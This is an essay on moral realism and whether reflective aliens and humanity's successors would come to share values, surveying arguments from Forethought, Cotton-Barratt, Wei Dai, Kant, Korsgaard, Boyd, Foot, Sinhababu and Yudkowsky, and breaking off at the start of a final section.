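# Moral realism and whether reflective aliens and humans would come to share values

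## The question and the five steps of the argument

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes, beliefs or practices. If torture is wrong in this sense, it would still be wrong in a world where everybody approved of it. Philosophers usually debate realism as a question about the standing of human morality, but it also bears on what to expect from other civilizations and from the distant future. If moral truths exist and any sufficiently intelligent species can find them, species with no common history might come to value the same things, much as they might arrive at the same physics. A galaxy full of aliens and a galaxy full of humanity's successors might then be alike in value. If no such truths exist, the two may not be alike, and any likeness would need another cause.

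The Chinese novelist Liu Cixin takes the pessimistic side in the afterword to the second novel of his *Three-Body Problem* trilogy, which is about an alien invasion of Earth. He complains that people who look up at the stars turn sentimental and imagine that extraterrestrials must obey a noble and universal moral code. He advises being "ready to attribute the worst of intentions to any Others". A philosophy blog post, Vacchablogga's *Moral realism and alien invasions* (2019), guesses at his reasoning. If moral realism is false, aliens are less likely to share human moral beliefs, including the belief that it is wrong to enslave intelligent creatures. They are therefore more likely to try to enslave humans, so humans should be on their guard.

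The argument depends mostly on its first inference, which the post supports by comparing morality with physics. Intelligent aliens probably know that nothing travels faster than light and that momentum is conserved, because these are facts about the world they share with us. If the wrongness of slavery is the same kind of fact, they might know it too. If it is more like a fact about what is funny or what tastes good, we have little reason to expect them to agree.

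The comparison is persuasive up to a point, but the argument relies on two assumptions that are easy to miss. The first is that a species discovers moral facts much as it discovers the conservation of momentum. A mistake about momentum makes a rocket miss its target, but it is not obvious what would expose a moral mistake in a similar way. The second is that a civilization's beliefs about slavery control what it does about slaves.

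### Terms

A *universal moral truth* is a moral truth with the same content for every reasoner, whatever its species or origin. *Reflection* means revising one's values in the light of more information, argument and consistency. This definition doesn't imply that reflection leads towards the truth, or even that the values ever stop changing. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. A *human-descended civilization* is any future civilization that arises from humanity, including biological, altered or artificial successors, so the human side of the comparison may be quite unlike present-day humans.

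Motivational internalism holds that a sincere moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation to act on it, so anyone who sincerely judges that stealing is wrong is at least somewhat motivated not to steal. Motivational externalism holds that someone can sincerely judge an act wrong and have no motivation to avoid it. Externalists therefore think there could be an amoralist, someone who makes moral judgments competently but is unmoved by them, while strict internalists deny this. Many internalists hold a weaker view. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Leonard Dung describes a conditional version on which moral judgments motivate only people who meet some further condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. This qualification matters a great deal for aliens, because nobody knows whether they would meet a condition that philosophers framed with humans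 in mind.

Wanting particular good things also differs from wanting the good as such. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, illustrates the difference with a woman named Alice. If Alice wants to help the poor and believes that this is best, but would carry on exactly as before if she learned that something else was better, she wants the good *de re*. If she wants to do whatever is in fact best, and so would change her aims on learning that she had been wrong, she wants the good *de dicto*. A newly discovered moral truth would immediately motivate only people who want the good de dicto. Moorhouse and MacAskill think most people today are better described as having a collection of things they like and wanting more of them.

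Finally, *convergence* means coming to agree from different starting points. Two civilizations converge in moral belief if they come to accept the same moral claims, in motive if they come to want the same things for their own sake, and in outcome if they bring about futures of similar value. One kind of convergence can easily occur without another. People who agree that they ought to give to charity often differ in whether they feel motivated to do it. Forethought imagines hedonists, who care only about bliss, striking a bargain with people who care mainly about wisdom, and building a single society of very blissful and very wise beings. The outcome suits both groups, even though their beliefs about value differ as much as before.

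### The argument

With these terms in hand, the optimistic argument has five steps:

1. Existence: some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes, beliefs or practices.
2. Universality: some of these truths have the same content for every reasoner, and they are rich enough to guide a whole civilization.
3. Discovery: intelligent civilizations that reflect tend to come to believe those truths.
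4. Motivation: civilizations that believe them come to have a strong motive to act on them.
5. Action: that motive governs what the civilization actually does.

If all five steps hold, alien and human-descended civilizations will tend to produce futures of similar value. The discovery step makes their beliefs converge, and the motivation step makes their motives converge, but outcomes converge only if the action step holds too. Any one step can fail while the others more or less hold.

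Two species could share values even if the first step, existence, fails and no moral claim is true independently of attitudes. For example, if they both raise slow-growing young in groups, they might both believe it is wrong to abandon a child, feel strongly about it, and organise their societies accordingly. Each species would be either mistaken or expressing what it happens to care about, but they would still agree in belief, motive and outcome. The later steps concern truths, so strictly speaking they would no longer apply.

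Universality is easier to overlook. Suppose that what is good for a creature depends on its nature, so that solitude is good for one species and company for another, whatever either of them thinks. Each species could learn the truth about its own good, care about it, act on it, and create a world that would be miserable for the other. One can combine the two truths into a single universal one, that each creature should be given what suits it, but learning what is good for itself does not oblige a species to care about what is good for others.

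On discovery, Forethought points out that much of the progress against slavery and discrimination came about because the victims protested, went on strike and argued their case. A future civilization might design digital minds that serve willingly, enjoy serving and never complain, and this might still be wrong. Even a conscientious civilization, fully ready to act on the truth, could miss this wrong forever because nobody would point it out.

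Motivation fails, for example, when someone becomes convinced of a duty to give money away and then keeps it. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent of almost any degree of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. If the thesis is true, greater intelligence would not necessarily prevent such failures.

Lastly, a civilization with the right beliefs and motives can still go wrong. Forethought lists several "blockers" that could cause this. Evolutionary pressures, rather than deliberate choice, might determine the long-run future, so that a society fails to act on a moral view that nearly everyone in it holds. Later generations who know better might also be unable to reverse an early decision.

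### Agreement without realism, and realism without agreement

Realism is therefore not sufficient for convergence, because it supplies only the existence step and the later steps can still fail. Forethought's essay holds that convergence in belief and motive is more likely if realism is true, but it also expects the true morality to strike most people as weird and even alien, because that morality does not depend on what people already want. If externalism is correct, people might learn this morality and not be moved by it. If internalism is correct, learning it would move them, and people who foresee this may prefer not to learn it. The essay suggests that something like this happens when people avoid being lectured about charity. Because the answer at one step can affect another, it is a mistake to assess each step in isolation and assume that the answers will fit together.

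Humans and aliens could also come to share values without moral realism being true. Vacchablogga suggests that evolution may have pushed humans towards certain moral beliefs, and that aliens who faced the same pressures may hold the same beliefs whether or not anything makes them true. Opponents of realism already apply this reasoning to humans in evolutionary debunking arguments. They argue that natural selection shaped moral beliefs without regard to their truth, so the beliefs lack support. Someone who accepts this argument might therefore expect a fair amount of agreement with aliens while denying that there is any moral truth.

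The demands of living together could have a similar effect. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher on the long-term future, imagines one society whose members deep down value paperclips and another whose members value staples. Both would probably prohibit theft and adopt sensible rules for allocating resources, since a society that tolerates theft would make fewer paperclips or staples. But their final goals would still differ, and once each had a galaxy to itself, one would fill it with paperclips and the other with staples. Agreement based on the needs of social life may well not extend beyond those needs.

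Vacchablogga's answer to the evolutionary objection is that aliens are still more likely to share human moral beliefs if realism is true than if it is false. Writing A for agreement and R for realism, the claim is

P(A | R) > P(A | not R).

This is plausible, and it is enough for the inference in Liu's argument. But it leaves open how large the difference is. The inequality holds if the two probabilities are 90% and 80%, in which case we should expect friendly aliens either way, or if they are 2% and 1%, in which case realism is barely reassuring.

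### Six possibilities

The choice between realism and anti-realism is thus too coarse for this purpose. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on the philosophy of decision-making, gives a finer list of six possibilities in metaethics, the study of what morality is rather than what it requires. Dai considers all six plausible. The list concerns what one should value and leaves out agreement that rival parties reach by bargaining.

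| Possibility | What holds if it is correct | Steps it grants |
|---|---|---|
| Shared preferences | There are facts about which preferences one should have, and species that build intergalactic civilizations tend to discover them. Exceptions are rare and minor. | All five |
| Divided minds | There are facts about what everyone should value. Most intelligent beings have a part of the mind that can find these facts and be moved by them, but that part lacks full control. | Existence, universality and discovery; motivation and action in part |
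| Shared method | There are no facts about what everyone should value, only facts about how to turn emotions, drives and vague intuitions into coherent preferences. | None for values; existence and universality for the method |
| Personal equilibrium | There are no facts of either kind, but each person's reflection settles on one answer. | None |
| Divergent reflection | Where a person's reflection ends depends on accidents, such as a cup of coffee beforehand or the order of the arguments. Facts about rationality remain. | None |
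| No norms at all | There are no normative facts, including facts about what is rational. | None |

The differences among the last three possibilities don't affect the five steps, but they matter to anyone who hopes that human beings will agree. If reflection is as sensitive as the coffee example suggests, a person can hardly count on agreeing with their later self, let alone with a neighbour. Under the shared method, two species could follow the same correct procedure without error and converge only in their beliefs about how to reflect. Their values would still differ because they applied the procedure to different drives.

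Dai labels the divided-minds possibility "externalist", which is a little misleading by the definitions above. In that scenario, moral facts motivate the moral part of the mind, but other parts sometimes override it. An internalist who thinks that moral motives can be weak could accept all of this. These beings end up with values that are compromises between the parts of their minds, so we would expect their civilizations to overlap in their moral values and differ in everything else they care about. The value of that overlap depends on how much of the future the moral part controls.

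The list also leaves out moral truths that nobody can discover and those that everybody discovers but nobody cares about. Dai mentions a view close to the first, attributing it to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. On this view, there are facts about what every intelligence should value, but only humans are likely to find those facts and be moved by them. Dai finds this an odd use of words and would reclassify the view as a form of relativism or subjectivism. However the view is classified, someone who holds it can affirm existence and universality and still expect aliens to behave as Liu fears.

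### Three scenarios

One can also ask, without using the labels, who would end up agreeing with whom. Forethought does this with three scenarios, each assuming reasonably good conditions for reflection. Convergence in this sense is demanding, because people must both arrive at the correct moral view and be motivated to promote the good de dicto (whatever it turns out to be).

- Almost no convergence: beings with different preferences hardly ever come together, even under good conditions.
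- Humans-only convergence: human beings generally converge with one another, while aliens and AI systems generally do not converge with them.
- Broad convergence: a reasonably high fraction of humans, aliens and AI systems converge with each other.

The essay argues that the humans-only scenario is less plausible than many people suppose. They find it natural because humans share a biology, a set of emotions and much of a history, and so seem likely to agree with each other long before they agree with aliens. But the scenario requires a lot of agreement. Other work by the same authors argues that a "mostly-great" future, one that captures most of the achievable value, is a very narrow target, and that hitting it takes agreement in great detail.

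Two people who both become classical utilitarians after long reflection would agree that the best future is the one with the greatest total of happiness minus suffering. They would still have to agree on what happiness is, which brains or other physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, out of a vast range that includes kinds nobody has ever had. Forethought argues that they would be extremely unlikely to reach the same answers with only their common human preferences to guide them, because human nature did not evolve to settle such questions.

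So if humans do converge, something stronger than human nature must be causing it. The essay offers two candidates. The arguments for the correct view might be much better than the arguments for any other, or value might be present in the nature of experience itself, so that anyone who has a good experience is thereby inclined to believe that it is good. Either of these would influence aliens too, which rules out the scenario in which humans converge with one another but not with aliens.

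The argument is good, but it relies on two assumptions. The first is that only a narrow range of futures would be nearly as good as the best. If the range is wide, rough agreement is enough, and a common human nature might well provide it. The second is that a pull strong enough to unite humanity would also reach other species. This is reasonable if the pull works through arguments, which any good reasoner can follow, but less clear if it works through experience. If beings learn what is good by feeling it, those with a different range of feelings may learn something different, or nothing. Forethought allows that the best experiences may be as inaccessible to most people as a human's are to a bat. A pull that works through feeling could easily unite the creatures that share those feelings without changing the values of others, which is roughly the humans-only scenario.

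Cotton-Barratt reaches a similar ranking by a different argument. A 2024 essay defends what it calls the convergent morality thesis, which holds that a non-tiny fraction of possible minds would, after full reflection, want approximately the same things as each other and as what humans would end up thinking good. Cotton-Barratt gives this a credence of about 75%, up from 60% in a draft two years earlier, and describes the figure as not robust. The evidence comes from humans. People seem able to make moral progress by reflecting, in that they reach conclusions whose supporting arguments would have persuaded their former selves. They also tend to move towards the views of clever people who have thought about a question for a long time. Reflection therefore makes values converge within some region of possible minds, but how far that region extends is an open question.

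Cotton-Barratt again reluctantly gives probabilities on that question. The first is a 40% chance that the apparent convergence among humans is local and disappears at higher levels of sophistication, so that each person ends up with different values. Cotton-Barratt gives a 15% chance that many humans converge on something peculiar to humanity, and a 45% chance that they converge on something more universal, which at least some aliens would share, perhaps mainly those whose moral intuitions also evolved in a social setting. The humans-only case gets the lowest probability because it is more complicated. It requires reflection to work one way within the species and another way outside it, while the alternatives need only a single pattern.

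The essay's 75% for convergence and 45% for the universal case are estimates for different claims. The 45% concerns ordinary reflection and assumes that humanity will outgrow whatever originally drove its moral intuitions, such as the advantage of producing more humans. The 75% also covers a less direct route, in which distant civilizations reach a shared aim through something like a grand bargain, each reasoning, without any contact, about what the others would do. Convergence here requires only a "non-tiny fraction of possible minds", which could be one mind in twenty. The thesis could therefore be true even if most alien civilizations disagreed with humanity, so 75% is not the probability that the next aliens humanity meets will share its values. The thesis is also a good deal weaker than the broad convergence of Forethought's third scenario.

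Neither source gives much reason to be confident in the humans-only view, but their case for doubting it is weaker than their agreement suggests. One argument depends on the target being narrow. The other assumes that simplicity is a good guide to how minds behave under reflection, but human psychology has many features that are common to the species and found nowhere else.

### What philosophers accept, and why the figures do not multiply

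It would be convenient to replace these guesses with the judgment of specialists, and the best evidence of that judgment is a survey that Bourget and Chalmers (2023) describe in *Philosophers on Philosophy*. In late 2020 they invited 7,685 philosophers, of whom 1,785 completed the questions and 228 of those gave metaethics as an area of specialization. Dung reports that 65.35% of these specialists accept or lean towards moral realism and 25.88% towards anti-realism. On moral motivation, 41.18% accept or lean towards internalism and 44.80% towards externalism. The figures for the whole group differ only slightly. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* puts realism at 62.07%, internalism at 41.01% and externalism at 39.33%.

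Realism gives the moral truths, and internalism gives the motive to act on them. Multiplying the figures for realism (65.35%) and internalism (41.18%) gives about 27%, but there are several reasons not to treat this as the chance that both are true.

Dung notes that realists are more likely than other philosophers to be externalists, and PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations* records a correlation of 0.194 between the two views. From the specialists' totals alone, the share who hold both realism and internalism could be anywhere from about 7% to 41%. If the same correlation holds among specialists, the share is about 22%. The correction is small but unwelcome, since it means realists are somewhat less inclined to think that believing a moral truth must motivate anyone.

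There is also no consensus on how to understand "realism", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, and Forethought points out that academic philosophers often count subjectivism as a less robust form of realism. If a subjectivist chooses "realism" on those grounds, that answer gives no reason to think aliens and humans would come to share values. On a more detailed question in the same survey, 26.56% favoured non-naturalism, 31.64% naturalist realism and 20.80% constructivism, which traces moral truth to the standpoint or procedures of reasoners. Whether constructivists count as realists depends on the definition, and whether their moral truths would be the same for aliens depends on which reasoners they have in mind.

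The survey figure for internalism doesn't measure support for the motivation step either. An externalist denies only that moral judgment *necessarily* motivates, and can still think that nearly every human being, and every other evolved social creature, cares about doing right. A conditional internalist can think that a psychologically abnormal alien would judge correctly and feel no motivation. The survey question doesn't distinguish strict from conditional internalism, and opinion on it is not very settled. Bourget and Chalmers found that in comparable departments the more popular answer switched from internalism to externalism between 2009 and 2020. The product of the two percentages also leaves out the universality, discovery and action steps entirely.

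The share of philosophers who accept a view is also not the probability that the view is true. Bourget and Chalmers say that philosophers' views might be some guide to the truth if philosophy tends to converge on it, but they don't claim that the views are a guide, because it is unclear whether philosophy does tend to converge on the truth. Their respondents were also a fairly narrow group. All were human, 1,430 of the 1,785 described themselves as analytic philosophers, and outside a handful of English-speaking countries the survey reached only people who publish in English.

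## Choosing which account of moral truth to test

A philosopher who tells a survey that moral realism is true has accepted only the existence step of the argument. Realists disagree about what moral facts are, including whether what is good varies by species, so asking how likely convergence is "if realism is true" is not very useful unless we specify which realism. For each account, we need to know whether the moral truth has the same content for aliens as for humans, and whether an alien who knew it would have any motive to act on it.

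Philosophers usually sort realists differently, into naturalists and non-naturalists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) treats naturalism as realism plus the claim that moral facts are natural facts, roughly the kind we learn about through scientific methods. Non-naturalists think moral facts are a further kind of fact, which science cannot discover. It is only partly true that non-naturalists expect one morality for the whole universe while naturalists expect a different one for each species.

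### Non-naturalism

The best-known non-naturalists include Thomas Nagel, Derek Parfit and David Enoch. In *The ethics of ET*, Mulgan describes non-naturalism as a belief in moral facts that are not specific to any culture or to human nature, and that any suitably sophisticated agent would perceive and find motivating.

The claim about content needs little further argument. Parfit compared moral truths to mathematical truths, and if the badness of agony is a fact of that sort, it depends on human beings no more than the prime numbers do. Nagel starts from the sufferer instead. He argues that someone with a bad headache can step back from their own point of view and see that the pain gives anyone a reason to want it gone. On his account, that reason doesn't depend on who has the pain, so an alien's headache would give the same reason.

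The claim about motive is more doubtful. Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that recognising another person's reason can move someone to act without a separate desire to help. But Parfit sharply distinguished whether a reason is good from whether it can move anyone, and Enoch accepts that a person might believe a moral truth and remain unmoved. Mulgan's description therefore combines a view of content that non-naturalists generally hold with a view of motive that some of them reject.

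Non-naturalism also doesn't tell us what the universal moral truths are, as Mulgan's own use of it shows. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why, given so many planets, we see no sign of anyone else. Mulgan argues that if we found life that had arisen independently of ours, life would have to be common, so its rarity couldn't explain the silence. Perhaps every species able to spread across the galaxy chooses not to. A single exception could undermine this explanation, so every such species would need to share the motive. Non-naturalism could supply that motive, provided that a civilization cannot understand the universe well enough to reshape it without also discovering objective values and coming to care about them.

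Even then the explanation works only for certain values. Aliens who discovered that they ought to maximise total welfare would fill the galaxy with happy beings, and we would notice. Mulgan therefore has to assume that they discover values whose effects we wouldn't notice, such as a duty to contemplate the universe without interfering. The argument gives non-naturalism only modest support, as Mulgan says, and a physical barrier to interstellar expansion would explain the silence without any assumptions about ethics. But it shows that non-naturalists can predict agreement among civilizations without knowing much about whether those civilizations would transform the galaxy or leave it alone.

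### Kant and Korsgaard on rational beings

Immanuel Kant held that the moral law binds every rational being, not just humans. His argument in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) starts from the premise that moral requirements are categorical, meaning that they bind people whatever they want. Wants differ from person to person and presumably more between species, so a law that binds regardless of them can't get its content from any object of desire. Without such objects, only the form of a law is left, namely that everyone could follow it. Kant concludes that we must act only on principles that we could at the same time will as universal laws.

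This shows what the law would be if there were one. To show that it binds us, Kant argues that any being who deliberates must regard itself as free, and so as not simply controlled by its impulses. A free will, he says, must still follow a law, but one it gives itself, and the only law that doesn't come from outside is the one just stated. The argument doesn't refer to human biology.

Greenberg (2011), answering a reader's question about ethics on other planets, infers from Kant's view that any rational species that evolved would have to share the moral judgments of all the others. This inference is too strong, because a standard can bind everyone even if some people get it wrong, just as the rules of arithmetic apply to a species that adds badly. Kant's argument, if it works, shows that moral standards bind every rational species, but leaves open whether every species would discover them.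 Nor does it guarantee shared motives. Mulgan notes that Kantians claim only that agents' motives should converge insofar as they behave rationally, and admit that real agents fall short.

Christine Korsgaard rebuilt the argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). Reflective creatures can ask whether an impulse gives them a reason to act, and they need an answer before they can act. They find answers in their practical identities, Korsgaard's term for descriptions under which people value themselves, such as parent, friend or citizen. A person can give up any particular identity, but anyone who reflects needs at least one, because without any they would have no reason to do anything. This need comes from being a creature that acts on reasons, which Korsgaard calls our humanity. Korsgaard argues that anyone who treats anything as a reason is already committed to valuing their humanity.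 Korsgaard also argues that reasons are public, much as the meanings of words are, so one can't consistently value humanity in oneself and ignore it in others.

"Humanity" here means a capacity for reflection, which aliens could also have. The last step is therefore crucial for relations between species, and it is also the hardest to accept. A tyrant who values his own reflective nature and treats everyone else's as a nuisance is monstrous, but he doesn't obviously contradict himself. Sharon Street, for example, denies that any particular values follow from the standpoint of a reasoner alone.

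Another difficulty, which Enoch raised in 2006, is that even if being an agent commits one to certain norms, a being might reply that it is content to be a "shmagent", something very like an agent but without the commitment. Among humans this can sound like a verbal trick, since we can't easily stop being agents. The possibility is more serious with aliens, because a civilization might plan, build and cooperate on a huge scale through minds that never ask whether their impulses are reasons.

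Korsgaard's theory is constructivist, so it doesn't quite count as realism under the definition used here. But it gives us reason to expect more agreement with aliens than several realist theories do.

### Goodness as a natural property

The Cornell realists, who include Richard Boyd and David Brink, are the naturalists who take the comparison with science most seriously. Boyd's *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988) starts from human needs. Some are physical, and others are psychological or social, such as the needs for friendship, cooperation, art and control over one's own life. The things that satisfy these needs tend to support one another when people have them in moderation, and mutual respect, democracy and access to education help keep them together. Boyd calls this a homeostatic cluster, by analogy with a body that keeps itself in balance. For Boyd, moral goodness consists in the cluster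 and the mechanisms that sustain it, and an action is good to the extent that it promotes them.

What belongs in the cluster is an empirical question. Boyd treats political history as a series of natural experiments. He thinks people could see how deeply peculiar slavery was only after they had learned something about the human good from the first limited democracies.

Boyd's list is of *human* goods, which raises the question of what an alien's list would contain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares goodness, on this view, to health. A human and an alien could both be healthy even if their bodies were nothing alike. Goodness might likewise be one property that takes very different forms in different species, in which case its content would be universal at a general level.

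Boyd's later additions to the theory, however, treat the cluster as something like a biological species, which keeps its identity through its history even while its characteristics change. Members of a human-descended civilization could then have needs quite unlike ours and still be talking about goodness, because an unbroken history would link their goods to ours. Aliens would have no such link. An animal on another planet would not be a tiger, however much it resembled one, and by the same reasoning a cluster of alien goods would not be the human cluster. Boyd doesn't draw this conclusion about aliens, but it seems hard to avoid if the comparison with species is meant literally.

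Boyd holds that nonhuman thinkers could understand all the facts about moral goodness and be entirely indifferent to them. In normal humans, sympathy both helps people see how others are faring and makes them care, so people who don't care usually make poor moral judgments too. But a mind could get the same knowledge from a good theory of psychology, as Boyd suspects some sociopaths and con artists do. An alien might likewise understand what is good for humans without caring about it.

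### Moral Twin Earth

Boyd also needs to explain how the word "good" comes to refer to this cluster, even though most people who use it have never heard of homeostasis. His answer draws on the causal theory of reference, which Hilary Putnam illustrated with a thought experiment. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H2O. People there call it "water". Most philosophers agree that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H2O, even if neither population knows any chemistry, because a word of this kind refers to whatever stuff regulates its use.

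Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons asked in the early 1990s whether "good" works the same way. They imagined a Moral Twin Earth whose inhabitants use "good" and "right" just as we do to guide decisions, and normally act on their judgments. But a different property regulates their use of the words. In the version that Väyrynen (2018), in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, works through, Earthlings apply "good" to whatever maximises overall happiness and resent people who fall short of that. Twin Earthlings apply it to acts that they can will as a universal law, and resent people who do anything else. Suppose that killing an innocent person would save many lives, and that an Earthling calls the killing good while a Twin Earthling calls it not good. The argument then runs as follows:

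1. If the causal theory is true of moral words, "good" refers in each community to the property that regulates its use there.
2. Maximising happiness regulates the word on Earth, and passing the universal-law test regulates it on Moral Twin Earth.
3. So the two words refer to different properties, and the Earthling and the Twin Earthling don't contradict each other. Both may be speaking the truth.
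4. But it seems clear that they do contradict each other. They disagree about whether the killing is good.
5. So the causal theory is false of moral words.

Horgan and Timmons aimed their argument at naturalism because naturalists had come to rely on the causal theory. G. E. Moore had argued in 1903 that "good" can't mean the same as "pleasant" or any other natural description, since we can always sensibly ask whether a pleasant thing is good. Cornell realists could reply that "water" doesn't mean the same as "H2O" either, and yet water is H2O. Without the causal theory, this reply needs some other account of how moral words refer to natural properties. Sayre-McCord points out in *Good on Twin Earth* that Horgan and Timmons themselves used their argument to defend noncognitivism, the view that moral judgments express attitudes instead of stating facts.

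Some naturalists reply by accepting that the two communities are not really disagreeing, a response that Rubin's *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) discusses. Merli's *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) argues that the example loses its force once someone fills in the details. As a fallback, it suggests that moral judgments are factual but the final "ought" before action expresses an attitude. The two communities would then conflict over what to do even if they agreed on all the facts. Brink argues that people who use moral words intend to pick out whatever justifies conduct between persons, so both communities could be talking about the same thing. Other critics distrust the intuition in step 4. Horgan and Timmons's *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth* defends that intuition against one attempt to debunk it.

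Väyrynen's own reply is the most useful for thinking about aliens. On Boyd's theory, "good" refers to a property only if that property causes people to use the word in a way that tends to make their beliefs about the property more accurate over time. If both communities keep reasoning without bias or bad luck and eventually converge, it is reasonable to say that they were talking about the same thing all along and had rival theories of it, so the causal theory agrees with the intuition. If they never converge despite such reasoning, at least one of them is failing to approach the truth about goodness. This might be because "good" plays a different role in its life, because it started with too many false beliefs, or because its methods are unreliable guides to goodness. In any of these cases, we can no longer be confident that the two words refer to the same property. The community that seems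 to have gone wrong might be making excellent progress on another property, which Väyrynen calls "quoodness".

This is a good defence of Boyd, but it doesn't make convergence more likely. On Väyrynen's account, whether humans and aliens mean the same thing by "good" depends partly on whether their reasoning would lead them to converge. So we can't use the fact that they both have a word for "good" to argue that they will converge.

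If the causal theory is true, Moral Twin Earth is also a case in which only the universality step fails. Each community has true beliefs and sincerely acts on them, but the two aim at different things. They might not notice this for a long time because, as Väyrynen points out, many actions have both properties. Keeping a promise, for example, usually makes people happier and passes the universal-law test. First contact could go smoothly, but trouble would come with large, unfamiliar choices, such as whether to sacrifice some people to make room for a much greater number of happy ones.

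Whether humans and aliens really disagree about what is "good" makes only a limited difference to whether they would come to share values. If they don't disagree, neither has a mistake to correct, and further argument about what is "good" is pointless. If they do, at least one side is wrong and might in principle find out, but the meaning of "good" doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Aristotelian naturalism

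Some naturalists openly accept that goodness depends on the species. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Philippa Foot begins with plants and animals. An oak needs deep, sturdy roots, so an oak with shallow ones is defective. A wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt is defective too, given how wolves live. Foot thinks we assess human character in the same way. People cannot live well together unless they can rely on one another's word, so someone who breaks promises has a natural defect of the will.

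Michael Thompson worked out the logic of such judgments. They rest on general statements about a life form, such as "wolves hunt in packs", which stay true even if many wolves don't. These facts don't depend on what anyone thinks of them, so the theory is a form of realism. But an intelligent species whose members lived alone and had no use for promises would have different virtues, and Foot rejected Kant's hope of deriving anything like human morality from rationality alone.

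Moral Twin Earth is less of a problem for this view. Aristotelians usually hold that the standard for "good" depends on the noun that follows it. A good knife is sharp and a good pillow is soft, but people who say these things aren't disagreeing about goodness. Similarly, a human who says that loyalty makes a good human and an alien who says that it doesn't make a good alien can both be right, and each can understand why the other is right. Well-formed members of each species would care about living by the norms of their own kind, but would have no particular motive to help the other kind live by its norms.

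It isn't clear, however, that Aristotelians can avoid Kant's view. Humans are naturally aggressive as well as sociable, so Aristotelians have to say which features of human life set the standard. Thompson and John McDowell answer that the distinctive form of human life is rational, so living according to it means living according to reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this seems to concede Kant's point, since the standard now comes from the form of practical reason and not from anything peculiar to humans. If so, the same ethics should apply to any life form that reasons. It would be difficult for an Aristotelian to hold both that norms come from biology and that aliens share them.

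### Hedonist realism

Neil Sinhababu is also a naturalist, but argues for a good that is the same for every creature capable of feeling it. He reasons that people disagree about so many moral questions that their usual ways of forming moral beliefs, such as through emotion and upbringing, must often lead them into error. Introspection is more reliable. I can tell that pleasure is good by attending to it when I enjoy something, just as I can tell that a lemon's yellow is bright by attending to my experience of it. So we can keep the belief that pleasure is good even if disagreement forces us to abandon our other moral beliefs.

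If this is right, aliens can make the same discovery on their own. They might take pleasure in bathing in liquid methane, but the theory places value in the pleasure and not in its source. This naturalist theory clearly has universal content, so it is a counterexample to Mulgan's claim that naturalism would give aliens different moral facts. A species that felt neither pleasure nor pain would be badly placed to learn about value, just as someone born blind is badly placed to learn about brightness, but the facts would be the same.

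The weak point is the step from one's own pleasure to everybody's. An alien might be certain from introspection that its own pleasure is good to have, yet conclude nothing about human pleasure. A hedonist can reply that the experience of yellow is bright whoever has it, and that pleasure is likewise good whoever has it. I don't see anything in introspection that settles this, because a creature can introspect only its own experiences.

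Creatures that feel pleasure generally want more of it for themselves, but Sinhababu also holds that desires, not beliefs, ultimately drive action. An alien could therefore become convinced that human pleasure matters as much as its own and still have no desire to bring it about.

### Yudkowsky's fixed standard

Eliezer Yudkowsky's account in *The Meaning of Right* is hard to place among these theories. It proposes that the word "right" stands for a very large computation. The computation covers whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and everything else humans care about. It also includes the moral arguments that would sway us if we heard them, which is why people can be wrong about what is right. Past slaveholders, for example, were mistaken by a standard they already partly held.

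The standard is fixed and is not simply whatever the speaker cares about. Yudkowsky's *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) illustrates this with a species whose passion is building "correct" heaps of pebbles. The correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles, but the Pebblesorters have never noticed this. They once followed a leader who favoured heaps of 91 (7 times 13), and later regretted this as an error. They fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957 (19 times 103), which ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19. They are nonetheless sure that any sufficiently intelligent machine would see which heaps are correct and build them.

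The Pebblesorters do have facts to discover, since whether a number is prime doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Humans can work out these facts faster than the Pebblesorters can, but have no desire to build the heaps. Of the five steps, existence, universality and discovery all hold for correct heaps, but motivation fails. Yudkowsky thinks the same is true in reverse. The Pebblesorters could learn exactly what humans mean by "right", agree that saving a child is right, and still have no desire to do it. Neither species would be making a mistake about the other's subject. This is close to the naturalists' bullet-biting reply to Moral Twin Earth, applied to minds that differ from ours much more than the Twin Earthers' do.

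Yudkowsky's *No Universally Compelling Arguments* gives a more general reason to expect such cases. Around two to the power of a trillion minds can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. And for any physical mind that accepts an argument, one could build another that is identical except for a small device that reverses its answer at the last moment. Whether an argument is compelling therefore depends on the mind that considers it.

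I think this is correct, but we can infer little about aliens from it. The same reasoning applies to arithmetic, since some possible mind rejects the proof that 91 is not prime, yet we would be astonished to meet a spacefaring species that couldn't multiply. We need to know how common such minds are among those that evolve and build civilizations, which an argument about all possible minds doesn't establish. Yudkowsky thinks compassion may be fairly common among evolved species, because it is close to the logic of cooperation that produced it, while laughter is probably much rarer.

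Wei Dai objects to this view's vocabulary. Dai wants to reserve "moral facts" for facts about value that *most* intelligent beings could discover and find at least somewhat motivating. If we use the phrase for a standard that only humans follow, someone who hears that moral facts exist will naturally expect aliens to share our values. The Pebblesorters could also propose the same theory with their own word in place of "right", and this symmetry leads people to call the view relativist. Yudkowsky can fairly answer that on his view, unlike ordinary relativism, the meaning of "right" does not change with the speaker. But Dai's usage is safer for predicting what aliens will do.

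### One principle or several

These theories are easier to compare once we separate two ways alien morality might differ from ours. Aliens might apply the same principles to different circumstances, or they might have different principles.

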